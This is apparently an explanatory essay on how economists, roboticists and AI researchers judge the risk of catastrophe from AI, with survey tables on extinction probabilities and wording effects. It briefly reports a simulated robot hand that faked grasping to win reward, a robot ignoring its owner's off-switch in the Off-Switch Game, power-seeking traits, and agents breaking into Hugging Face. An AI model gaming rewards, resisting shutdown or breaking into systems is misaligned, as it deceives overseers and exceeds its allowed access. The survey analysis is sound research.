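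The $100,000 would pay for removing the whole risk, but nobody knows how to do that, so Jones has to assume how much safety spending reduces the risk. In his main case, spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of a 1% risk, and unlimited spending would remove half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. The best share of output averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

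The weakest part of Jones's model is the effect of the spending, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of extinction. The result also depends on the size of the risk. By Jones's approximate rule, the best amount to spend in his main case falls to zero once the risk is below about a third of 1%. Carlsmith's 5% is far above that threshold and the 0.2% implied by the superforecasters' answers is below it, although both figures cover a longer period than Jones's decade. People who accept everything else in the model could still disagree about whether to spend hundreds of billions of dollars or nothing.

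*Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, makes a similar case about catastrophes in general. It argues that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify much more spending on prevention, without appealing to the distant future. These arguments support the priority claim but assume the danger claim. Jones did not estimate the risk himself. He considered the problem because of AI researchers' warnings and chose 1% as a cautious figure, so his papers add no evidence that the danger is real.

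### Economists who expect less

Jones's 10% growth is far above what most economists expect. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He thinks most of the tasks AI can affect today are of low value, or AI can't yet do them reliably, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the middle of his estimates for the GDP gain from AI at 1.25% in total over ten years. The same paper models a scenario from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner in which growth reaches 30% a year by the end of this decade.

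AI could be dangerous even if it adds little to economic growth, though the two are connected. Jones points out that AI is most likely to be dangerous in a world where it also greatly raises living standards. Anyone who accepts Acemoglu's forecast of slow growth therefore has some reason to think that superintelligence is not close. But slow growth also makes any remaining risk harder to justify. In Jones's first model, an AI that added one percentage point a year to consumption growth would be worth using only if the yearly risk of extinction were below about 0.17%. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have also shown that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when its harms are hard to reverse.

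Some economists doubt the risk estimates. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the results of such a radical change, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that the risk is 7% rather than 3%, but it gives no reason to think the risk is close to zero.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish offered a more testable argument the same year. People who expect to be either very rich or dead in twenty years have little reason to save, so investors who expected either outcome would demand high interest rates on long-term loans. Long-term rates, after inflation, were low, and they inferred that markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether safe or unsafe. Investors risk their own money on such judgments, which is some reason to take them seriously, but they have been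 badly wrong together in the past, including about American mortgages before 2008.

### Polls of economists

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 took part. Some study AI or technological change. Others are prominent in the profession generally, including Nobel laureates and members of the Clark Center's panel of American economists, who are regularly polled on public policy. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for nonresponse bias.

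The economists estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI in 2030. In the most advanced, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. On average, the economists gave this a 14% chance, and gave 47% to a middle scenario in which AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories. If the most advanced scenario happened, the median economist expected American growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. The economists thought growth in that case was 80% likely to fall between 1% and 7%, and even the upper end of that range is below Jones's 10%.

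The institute's reported results cover growth, productivity, employment, wealth and support for six economic policies, such as retraining and a universal basic income. In explaining their growth forecasts, some economists did mention existential risk as an unlikely event that could upset those forecasts. This doesn't show how many economists worry about it, or how much. Growth forecasts are also a poor guide to such worries. An economist who sees a 95% chance of ordinary growth and a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably give 2.5% as her median forecast, and so could a colleague with no fear of extinction.

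In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes economists, forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives one median for all the experts together. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 60 economists among its 277 experts. If economists are still about a fifth of the panel, they could hold quite different views from the rest without moving that median much. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between economists and the other expert groups in the first three waves. That is some reason to expect economists to be about as worried as the others, but the evidence is indirect because the institute left its main questions about risk for later waves.

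### Roboticists who doubt the danger

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. In a 2014 essay he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. He argued in 2017 that people tend to judge a machine as they would judge a person. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing frisbee also knows roughly how big a frisbee is and that nobody eats one, but software that labels the photograph correctly may not know either fact. Chatbots can now supply both facts, so the example is out of date, but the warning still applies to anyone who infers general ability from a high test score.

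Brooks also expects change to be slow. He writes on his blog that technologies such as domestic electrification and container shipping each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world economy. He sees no reason to expect humanoid robots or language models to do it quickly. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks people would learn from many weaker machines before they met a dangerous one.

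Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, set out a different objection in the *Observer* in 2014. For a superintelligence to cause disaster, people would have to build a machine equal to a human, and the machine would have to understand how it works and use that understanding to make itself superintelligent. It would then have to start consuming resources, by accident or malice, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield thought this possible but improbable, and feared that concern about it drew attention away from threats such as climate change and bioterrorism.

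Carlsmith later put numbers on this kind of reasoning. If each of Winfield's five conditions has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. Most people would call that improbable, but it is high enough to support the danger claim. Winfield's stronger point is that better-understood threats compete for the same attention.

The state of robotics is another reason for doubt. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text, but nobody has a comparable record of robots handling objects. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the speed of progress will depend on getting high-quality training data and on combining AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Until robots can repair power stations and make computer chips, a machine that killed everyone would soon stop working too. This is a good argument against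 a sudden extinction in the near future, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, since a machine that excelled at persuasion or earning money could get people to do its physical work.

### Roboticists who share the concern

Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who both built their careers in robotics at Berkeley, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with 23 others. Their field gives them reason to take misalignment seriously, because robots trained by reward sometimes learn to look successful without doing the task. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it seemed to be grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

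*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Abbeel and Dragan wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, examines when a robot would have a reason to let people switch it off. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether its owner would want it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and she can stop it, she will allow the good action and prevent the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot does better by leaving her in control of the switch.

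The result depends on the robot being unsure whether the action is good. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and one that thinks its owner often makes mistakes may do better by ignoring her. The paper is therefore both a proposal and a warning about confident machines. It also suggests that the problem can be studied before anyone builds a superintelligence, which partly answers Winfield's worry about wasted effort.

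### Walsh's survey, and the questions nobody asked

In early 2017, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, surveyed 101 robotics experts, 200 authors from AI conferences and 548 readers of an article on the news site *The Conversation*. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* compares their views on which of 70 occupations machines could threaten within two decades and when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI as a machine that matches typical people in most professions.

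| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations at risk, mean out of 70 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Year with a 10% chance of such a machine, median | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| Year with a 50% chance, median | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| Year with a 90% chance, median | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

Roboticists and AI researchers gave similar answers, and the small difference in the number of jobs could easily be due to chance. Both groups were much more cautious than the readers. Walsh concluded that society might have longer to prepare than the public feared, but the readers had chosen to take part and most had a degree, so they were not a representative sample of the public. He sent questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied, and he gives no response rate for them. The dates are now mainly of historical interest, because in 2017 Walsh could still list natural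 language among the fundamental problems AI had not solved.

None of Walsh's eight questions was about danger. This kind of gap is easy to overlook. In 2016, Oren Etzioni polled 80 fellows of a leading AI association, including Brooks, and asked only when superintelligence would arrive. No one chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose later than that, and 25% chose never. Etzioni reported the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". But three-quarters of the fellows accepted that superintelligence would come, and someone who expects it in 40 years can still be afraid of it.

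More recent surveys have not filled the gap for roboticists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions a LEAP wave on robotics, but Wave 2 grouped the panel's experts into computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy researchers. Forecasts about robots from such a panel don't show what roboticists as a group think. Some roboticists have probably also answered the large surveys of AI conference authors, but the main results don't report them separately. No published poll seems to ask roboticists as a profession how likely a catastrophe is, or whether preventing one should be a priority.

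Philosophers are in much the same position, even though they developed many of the arguments. In the largest survey of the profession, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, about 39% of those who answered a question on AI consciousness accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. None of the survey's 100 questions was about whether such systems would be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom came closer in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which asked about the long-run effects on humanity. They addressed their questionnaire to researchers in AI "or the theory of artificial intelligence" and invited people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. But many people at such a conference are computer scientists, and the philosophers who go already find the subject important.

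## What probability do AI researchers give to an extremely bad outcome?

Müller and Bostrom were among the first to ask AI researchers how likely a disaster is. In their 2012–2013 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they used an early version of the question in which people divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied.

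| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All four | 549 | 170 | 18% |

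On average, respondents gave another 13% to outcomes that were bad on balance, which put the overall chance of HLMI turning out badly at about one in three. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050.

The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on the people at the two conferences on general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Like the philosophers, they had chosen to attend a conference on the subject. The most cited authors gave a figure of 8%, but this is also rough because only 29 of them replied. The poll shows that some respected researchers took the danger seriously before the recent boom in AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how many did.

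### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has since asked a much broader population nearly the same question in the four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In each of the first three rounds, the median respondent gave the worst of the five outcomes a probability of 5%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A separate team asked the same question in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

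The other figures changed more between 2022 and 2023. The mean for this outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In the same period, ChatGPT appeared and two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide publicity. Respondents did not become more pessimistic, even though the date by which they saw an even chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer.

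In the 2023 round, which is the most cited, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 authors who had published the year before at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. All of them were meant to answer the question about HLMI, and each also received one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. Because of the random assignment, the three groups should have held similar views, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

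| Short name | What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI question | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Any-cause question | Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
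| Loss-of-control question | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question | Future AI advances causing the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The any-cause question covers every way AI might cause a catastrophe, including terrorists using it to design a virus. The loss-of-control question excludes such misuse and is the closest of the four questions to the superintelligence problem. The 100-year question also covers every cause but sets a deadline.

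Writers often omit these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4% as a mean "extinction risk within 100 years" and leaves out disempowerment, as did Aaron Scher's summary of the survey.

The best-known summary of the survey is that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Those are the lowest and highest figures in the table's last column, and the range comes from the question's four wordings. The figures are shares of respondents, not estimates of the chance of extinction. On three of the four wordings, most respondents gave less than a 10% chance.

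### How a median of 5% goes with a mean of 16%

On the any-cause question, the mean is more than three times the median. Ten invented answers show how this happens:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 80%.

The median of the ten answers is 5% and the mean is 15.8%. The two highest answers make up 120 of the 158 percentage points in the total. If the highest answer had been 20% instead of 80%, the mean would have been 9.8% and the median would still have been 5%.

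Someone reporting on these ten people could truthfully write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that the average estimate is 16%, or that 40% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. All three statements describe the same answers but would give readers quite different impressions.

The median is the better guide to what an ordinary researcher thinks, because a few extreme answers have little effect on it. The mean is more useful to someone who must choose a single probability to act on and has no idea which of the ten is right. If she adopted the view of one of them at random, her probability would on average be 15.8%. But using the mean assumes that the person who said 80% is as reliable as everyone else, and a careless answer of 80% affects the mean far more than a careless answer of 0%.

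### Optimists who see a danger

On the HLMI question in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This group made up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

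A researcher who gives 75% to good outcomes, 15% to neutral ones, 5% to bad ones and 5% to extinction could be cited as evidence of both optimism in the field and fear of extinction. General questions about optimism therefore reveal little about whether researchers see a risk of disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". Many of these optimists may also have seen a small chance of disaster, which they had no way to express in their answer.

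### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, almost two years after it collected the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covers 1,580 researchers. On the any-cause question, the median was 10%, twice the 2023 median, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three direct questions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

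The median doubled, but opinion shifted much less. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say 7%. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the any-cause question had already given at least 10%, so only a few more had to do so for the median to jump from 5% to 10%. In the invented answers above, if the two people who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median would have doubled, but the mean would have risen by only one point, from 15.8% to 16.8%.

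Combining the three direct questions gives a steadier comparison. In 2023, about 47% of the people who answered them gave a probability of at least 10%, and the mean was between 16% and 17%. In 2024, the figures were 51% and 18.2%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase in samples this large, so researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried.

These answers are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Respondents gave them 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the results can't show whether that incident, or the progress of 2025 and 2026, has changed researchers' minds.

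### How much the wording matters

ESPAI's questions about dates provide the clearest evidence that wording affects the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls HLMI. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labour. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

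Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50%. The figures for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for the last round come from Portfolio.

| Round | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
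|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nobody knows why the gap is so large. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents had to think about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they gave a date for all occupations, and these examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have thought of occupations as involving physical work and of tasks as mental. Others may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

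A smaller change in the question also made a large difference to the answers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how likely HLMI was by certain years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. In 2023, the first group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 34 years, and the second group within 17. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

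The extinction questions contain puzzles of the same kind. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% to a catastrophe caused by loss of control, but 5% to a catastrophe caused by AI advances in any way. The second includes the first, so it can't be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, and some of the difference may be due to chance. But the medians differed in the same way in 2022. Probably a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, and people judge what they can easily imagine to be more likely.

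The second puzzle is that largely the same people gave different answers depending on the question. On the HLMI question, they gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, but on the questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was between 14% and 19%. If anything, the HLMI figure should be higher, because respondents to that question had to assume that very capable machines exist, and "extremely bad" could include more than extinction and disempowerment. A few respondents may think that weaker AI could cause a catastrophe before HLMI arrives, but the question format is a more likely explanation. Someone who divides 100% among five outcomes has to leave room for the other four, while someone asked only about extinction can write 50% without thinking about the rest.

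AI Impacts regards the answers to its questions as mostly consistent. That is fair for the medians, which are all 5% or 10%, but the means vary much more between questions. A difference between 5% and 10% is about as large as a change of wording can produce, so it doesn't support strong conclusions.

The worse possibility is that all the answers are too high because people are bad at estimating small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million when they were first shown the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers work with probabilities and know the subject, which may protect them from an effect of that size. But if they overestimate the risk by even a factor of 20, a supposed 5% risk is really 0.25%, which is too small to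 justify any safety spending in Jones's main model.

### Advanced AI is not the same as superintelligence

None of the four questions mentions superintelligence. One is about HLMI, which is less advanced than superintelligence. The other three are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and respondents had to decide for themselves how advanced those would be.

Respondents treated HLMI and superintelligence as separate events. AI Impacts also asked how soon after HLMI there would be AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", which is close to superintelligence. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, the median respondent gave this a 60% chance within 30 years of HLMI. In 2023, the median was again 60% within 30 years, and 10% within two years. Respondents also considered the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten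 times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely to be right as wrong.

The danger claim concerns what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, and the ESPAI answers can't easily be turned into a probability of that kind. Suppose a researcher answers 6% to the any-cause question. She thinks only a superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe, and that there is a 60% chance anyone will ever build one. Her probability of catastrophe if it is built is then

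6% ÷ 60% = 10%.

A colleague might also answer 6%, but only because he fears engineered viruses, while believing that a superintelligence would be harmless. Their answers look the same in the survey results.

Another set of questions suggests that many respondents doubted one step in the usual argument for danger. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one trait, "take actions to attain power", which is the behaviour Carlsmith's argument depends on. But that chance could still be, say, 30%, and the question covered only the next twenty years.

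### Do the questions presuppose the risk?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the point of view of people who already fear that AI will destroy humanity. Some asked respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher believes. He argued that almost any answers to such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

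Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that its questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team asked about extreme outcomes in four different ways and got similar answers. She also told *Scientific American* that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should be devoted to finding out.

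Her reply answers part of Dietterich's objection. Only one of the four questions requires respondents to assume that HLMI exists, and the other three produced higher means without that assumption. The HLMI question is also balanced, since it offers two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one, and anyone who thinks extinction is absurd can give it 0%. Even so, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which is hard to explain if only the people who wrote the survey are worried.

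But all four questions mention extinction. If mentioning a disaster leads people to give it a few per cent out of politeness or caution, all four results will be too high, and their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Survey designers could check this by asking the same researchers about a disaster whose frequency scientists know fairly well, such as a large asteroid impact. If the researchers gave that 5% too, their answers about AI would deserve much less weight.

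Dietterich is also partly right that almost any result could sound alarming. Even a median of 0.1% would imply eight million expected deaths if the outcome were extinction. This is a reason to use the answers carefully, but not to avoid asking the question. Researchers were free to give answers with a median that low, which would have greatly helped sceptics.

Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire without saying how the fire will start, because it has records of thousands of earlier fires. Researchers who estimate the chance of extinction from AI have no such records, so they can only think through the ways it might happen. Two people who both answer 10% may have imagined different events. The loss-of-control question narrows the possibilities a little, but it doesn't specify what the systems would be able to do, when they would exist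 or why people would fail to control them.

Other researchers who consider the risk negligible may have stopped at the same questions as Dietterich, for the same reason. If many did, their answers of zero are missing from the data and the published figures are too high.

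## Do AI researchers treat it as a priority when asked in other ways?

Most researchers have probably never worked out a probability of human extinction, so those asked for one in a survey may make up a number on the spot. Other pollsters have asked whether society should do more about safety, whether a statement is true, or what worries researchers most about AI. The share who seem to take the problem seriously ranges from 3% to 72%, depending on the question.

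### The dispute of 2016

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set out to check Müller and Bostrom's results. He thought their poll gave too little weight to leading researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, who are distinguished researchers, and 80 of them (41%) replied.

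Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when it would arrive. He added the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years" to the 25% who chose "never", and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. But "more than 25 years" had no upper limit, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to give the same answer as one who expected it in 2500.

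Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat to humanity, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. They added that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close. He had argued that controlling it would be hard, which is a reason to start work on the problem early. Engineers who expect a dam to fail in 40 years can worry about it today, especially if a replacement takes 30 years to build.

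Even so, Etzioni's poll has some bearing on the priority claim, which is that the problem deserves attention now. A fellow who thought superintelligence was centuries away had a fair reason to leave the problem to people who would know more about the machines. But such estimates can change quickly. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the fellows who replied to Etzioni, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

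### More safety research

AI Impacts asked researchers more directly the same year, in the first round of its survey, how much society should "prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The five options ran from "much less" to "much more". Of the 167 who answered, 49% chose "more" or "much more". That share was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 72% in December 2024, according to Portfolio.

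Most of that increase came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a different team had already got 68% from a similar question in 2019. The median respondent in that survey gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, so many researchers evidently want more safety research without thinking that disaster is likely.

Respondents may also want safety research for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. AI Impacts defined it as work aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. That covers work on software that discriminates against job applicants as well as work on machines that escape human control. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI, which made no difference to the results. So the 72% is good evidence for a modest claim about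 the priority of AI risks in general, but weaker evidence for the same claim about superintelligence.

The question was also easy to say yes to. It mentioned no cost and no other use for the money, and a person who wanted safety's share of research spending to rise from 1% to 2% would have counted the same as one who wanted it to rise to a third. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests one reason to say no, which is that more safety work would be harmful if it failed to make AI safer and instead strengthened lobbying for bad policies.

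### An important problem, but not one to work on first

AI Impacts has also asked specifically about alignment. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may carry out a request to the letter and still miss what people really wanted. They then answered three questions about the problem that the argument describes.

The first question was "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" In 2023, 41% of respondents called it a very important problem and another 13% called it "among the most important problems in the field". The second question was how valuable it is to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Respondents generally did not think this work was more valuable, and in 2016 more than 60% thought it was less valuable. The third question was how hard the problem is, and 57% said it was harder or much harder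 than other problems in AI.

Researchers who called alignment very important and very hard may have given it no special priority because they saw no promising way to work on it. The LessWrong commentary calls it "crazy" not to rank alignment among the field's most important problems, but it also quotes a remark, usually credited to the mathematician Richard Hamming, that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. A doctor in 1850, for example, could have considered cancer a terrible disease and still spent his career on clean water, because he knew how to provide it.

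Their answers count more against the strong form of the priority claim than against the modest one. Someone who thinks alignment deserves a tenth of the field's effort and gets a hundredth would want far more work on it, but could still consider many other problems just as valuable.

Answers to another question in the 2023 survey give sceptics some support. AI Impacts asked how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" result from misunderstandings of AI research. Of 671 respondents, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The wording leaves it unclear which people are meant, and AI Impacts suggests that the answers may reflect a low opinion of the public's understanding. A researcher who worries about alignment could still think that most other people's concerns come from misunderstandings.

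### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

In 2022 Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in language processing, the branch of AI that later produced chatbots, whether they agreed or disagreed with a list of statements. One was that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

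The statement is about danger, but it doesn't match the danger claim exactly. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors who rebuild, so a person could agree without expecting an existential catastrophe. They could also agree without expecting superintelligence, since a much simpler system might cause a catastrophe if it misclassified a flock of birds as incoming missiles. On the other hand, the statement covers only decisions that AI systems make, which seems to leave out a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

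"Plausible" is the hardest word to interpret, because one person may call a 1% chance plausible while another reserves the word for chances above 20%. A researcher who put the chance at 5% and disagreed with the statement would be counted with a colleague who put it at zero. The 64% therefore includes an unknown number of people who would accept that the danger is too large to ignore.

Michael and colleagues also asked researchers whether understanding the possible development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field. A little over half agreed, which is more than thought such a catastrophe plausible. The difference is reasonable if some of them wanted to study the benefits or find out whether there was any danger.

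Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target population took part, or about 5%. With a response rate this low, even a modest difference between those who answered and those who did not could have changed the result considerably.

### What worries researchers most

The University College London survey is the main evidence that researchers care about things other than superintelligence. Karanam analysed 3,718 answers to an open-ended question. The respondents came from over 90 countries and worked in universities, companies and governments.

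The team first tried to sort the answers automatically but found that reading them worked better. Karanam did most of the labeling and acknowledges that it required subjective judgment. Answers could receive more than one label, and many must have, because the percentages for all the labels add up to about 137%. The table shows the four most common labels and six others that bear on how researchers see the superintelligence problem.

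| Label | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People using AI to do harm on purpose | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Unemployment and lost opportunities | 7.1% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
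| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears about AI being unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

Even the most common worry appeared in only about one answer in nine, so 3.4% is less negligible than it sounds. It is about a third of the share for malicious use and close to the shares for bias, privacy and inequality, which nobody would say AI researchers ignore.

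The choice of labels also affected the figure. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable and general. Karanam filed this under disempowerment, although AI Impacts' questions treat permanent and severe disempowerment as equivalent to extinction. Another wrote that AGI was approaching and that "we are not ready in terms of safety", which Karanam filed under safety. Together, the labels for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment cover between 4% and 10.4% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. The upper figure is about the same as the share for malicious use.

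Grouping related answers also raises the totals for other worries. Karanam found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. On any reasonable grouping, more researchers worry about how people will use AI than about what AI will do by itself.

### How 3% fits with a median of 5%

The London figure counts people's greatest worries, while the 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey is a probability. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and thought it nearly certain that AI would spread misinformation, many might name misinformation as their greatest worry, because they see it every day and expect it to get worse. The London figure could then be 3% or even 0%, while the AI Impacts median would be exactly 5%.

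AI Impacts' respondents show a similar pattern. In the 2024 round, it described eleven possible developments and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals got 46% and 43%. Yet in the same round, about half of those who answered the direct questions on extinction or disempowerment gave a probability of at least 10%. If AI Impacts had asked these researchers for their single greatest worry, few would probably have named existential risk.

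AI Impacts' concern figures are also hard to interpret because they don't show whether respondents thought a scenario was likely, terrible or both. A respondent could give the same rating to near-certain harm from fake videos and a small chance of losing control of the world.

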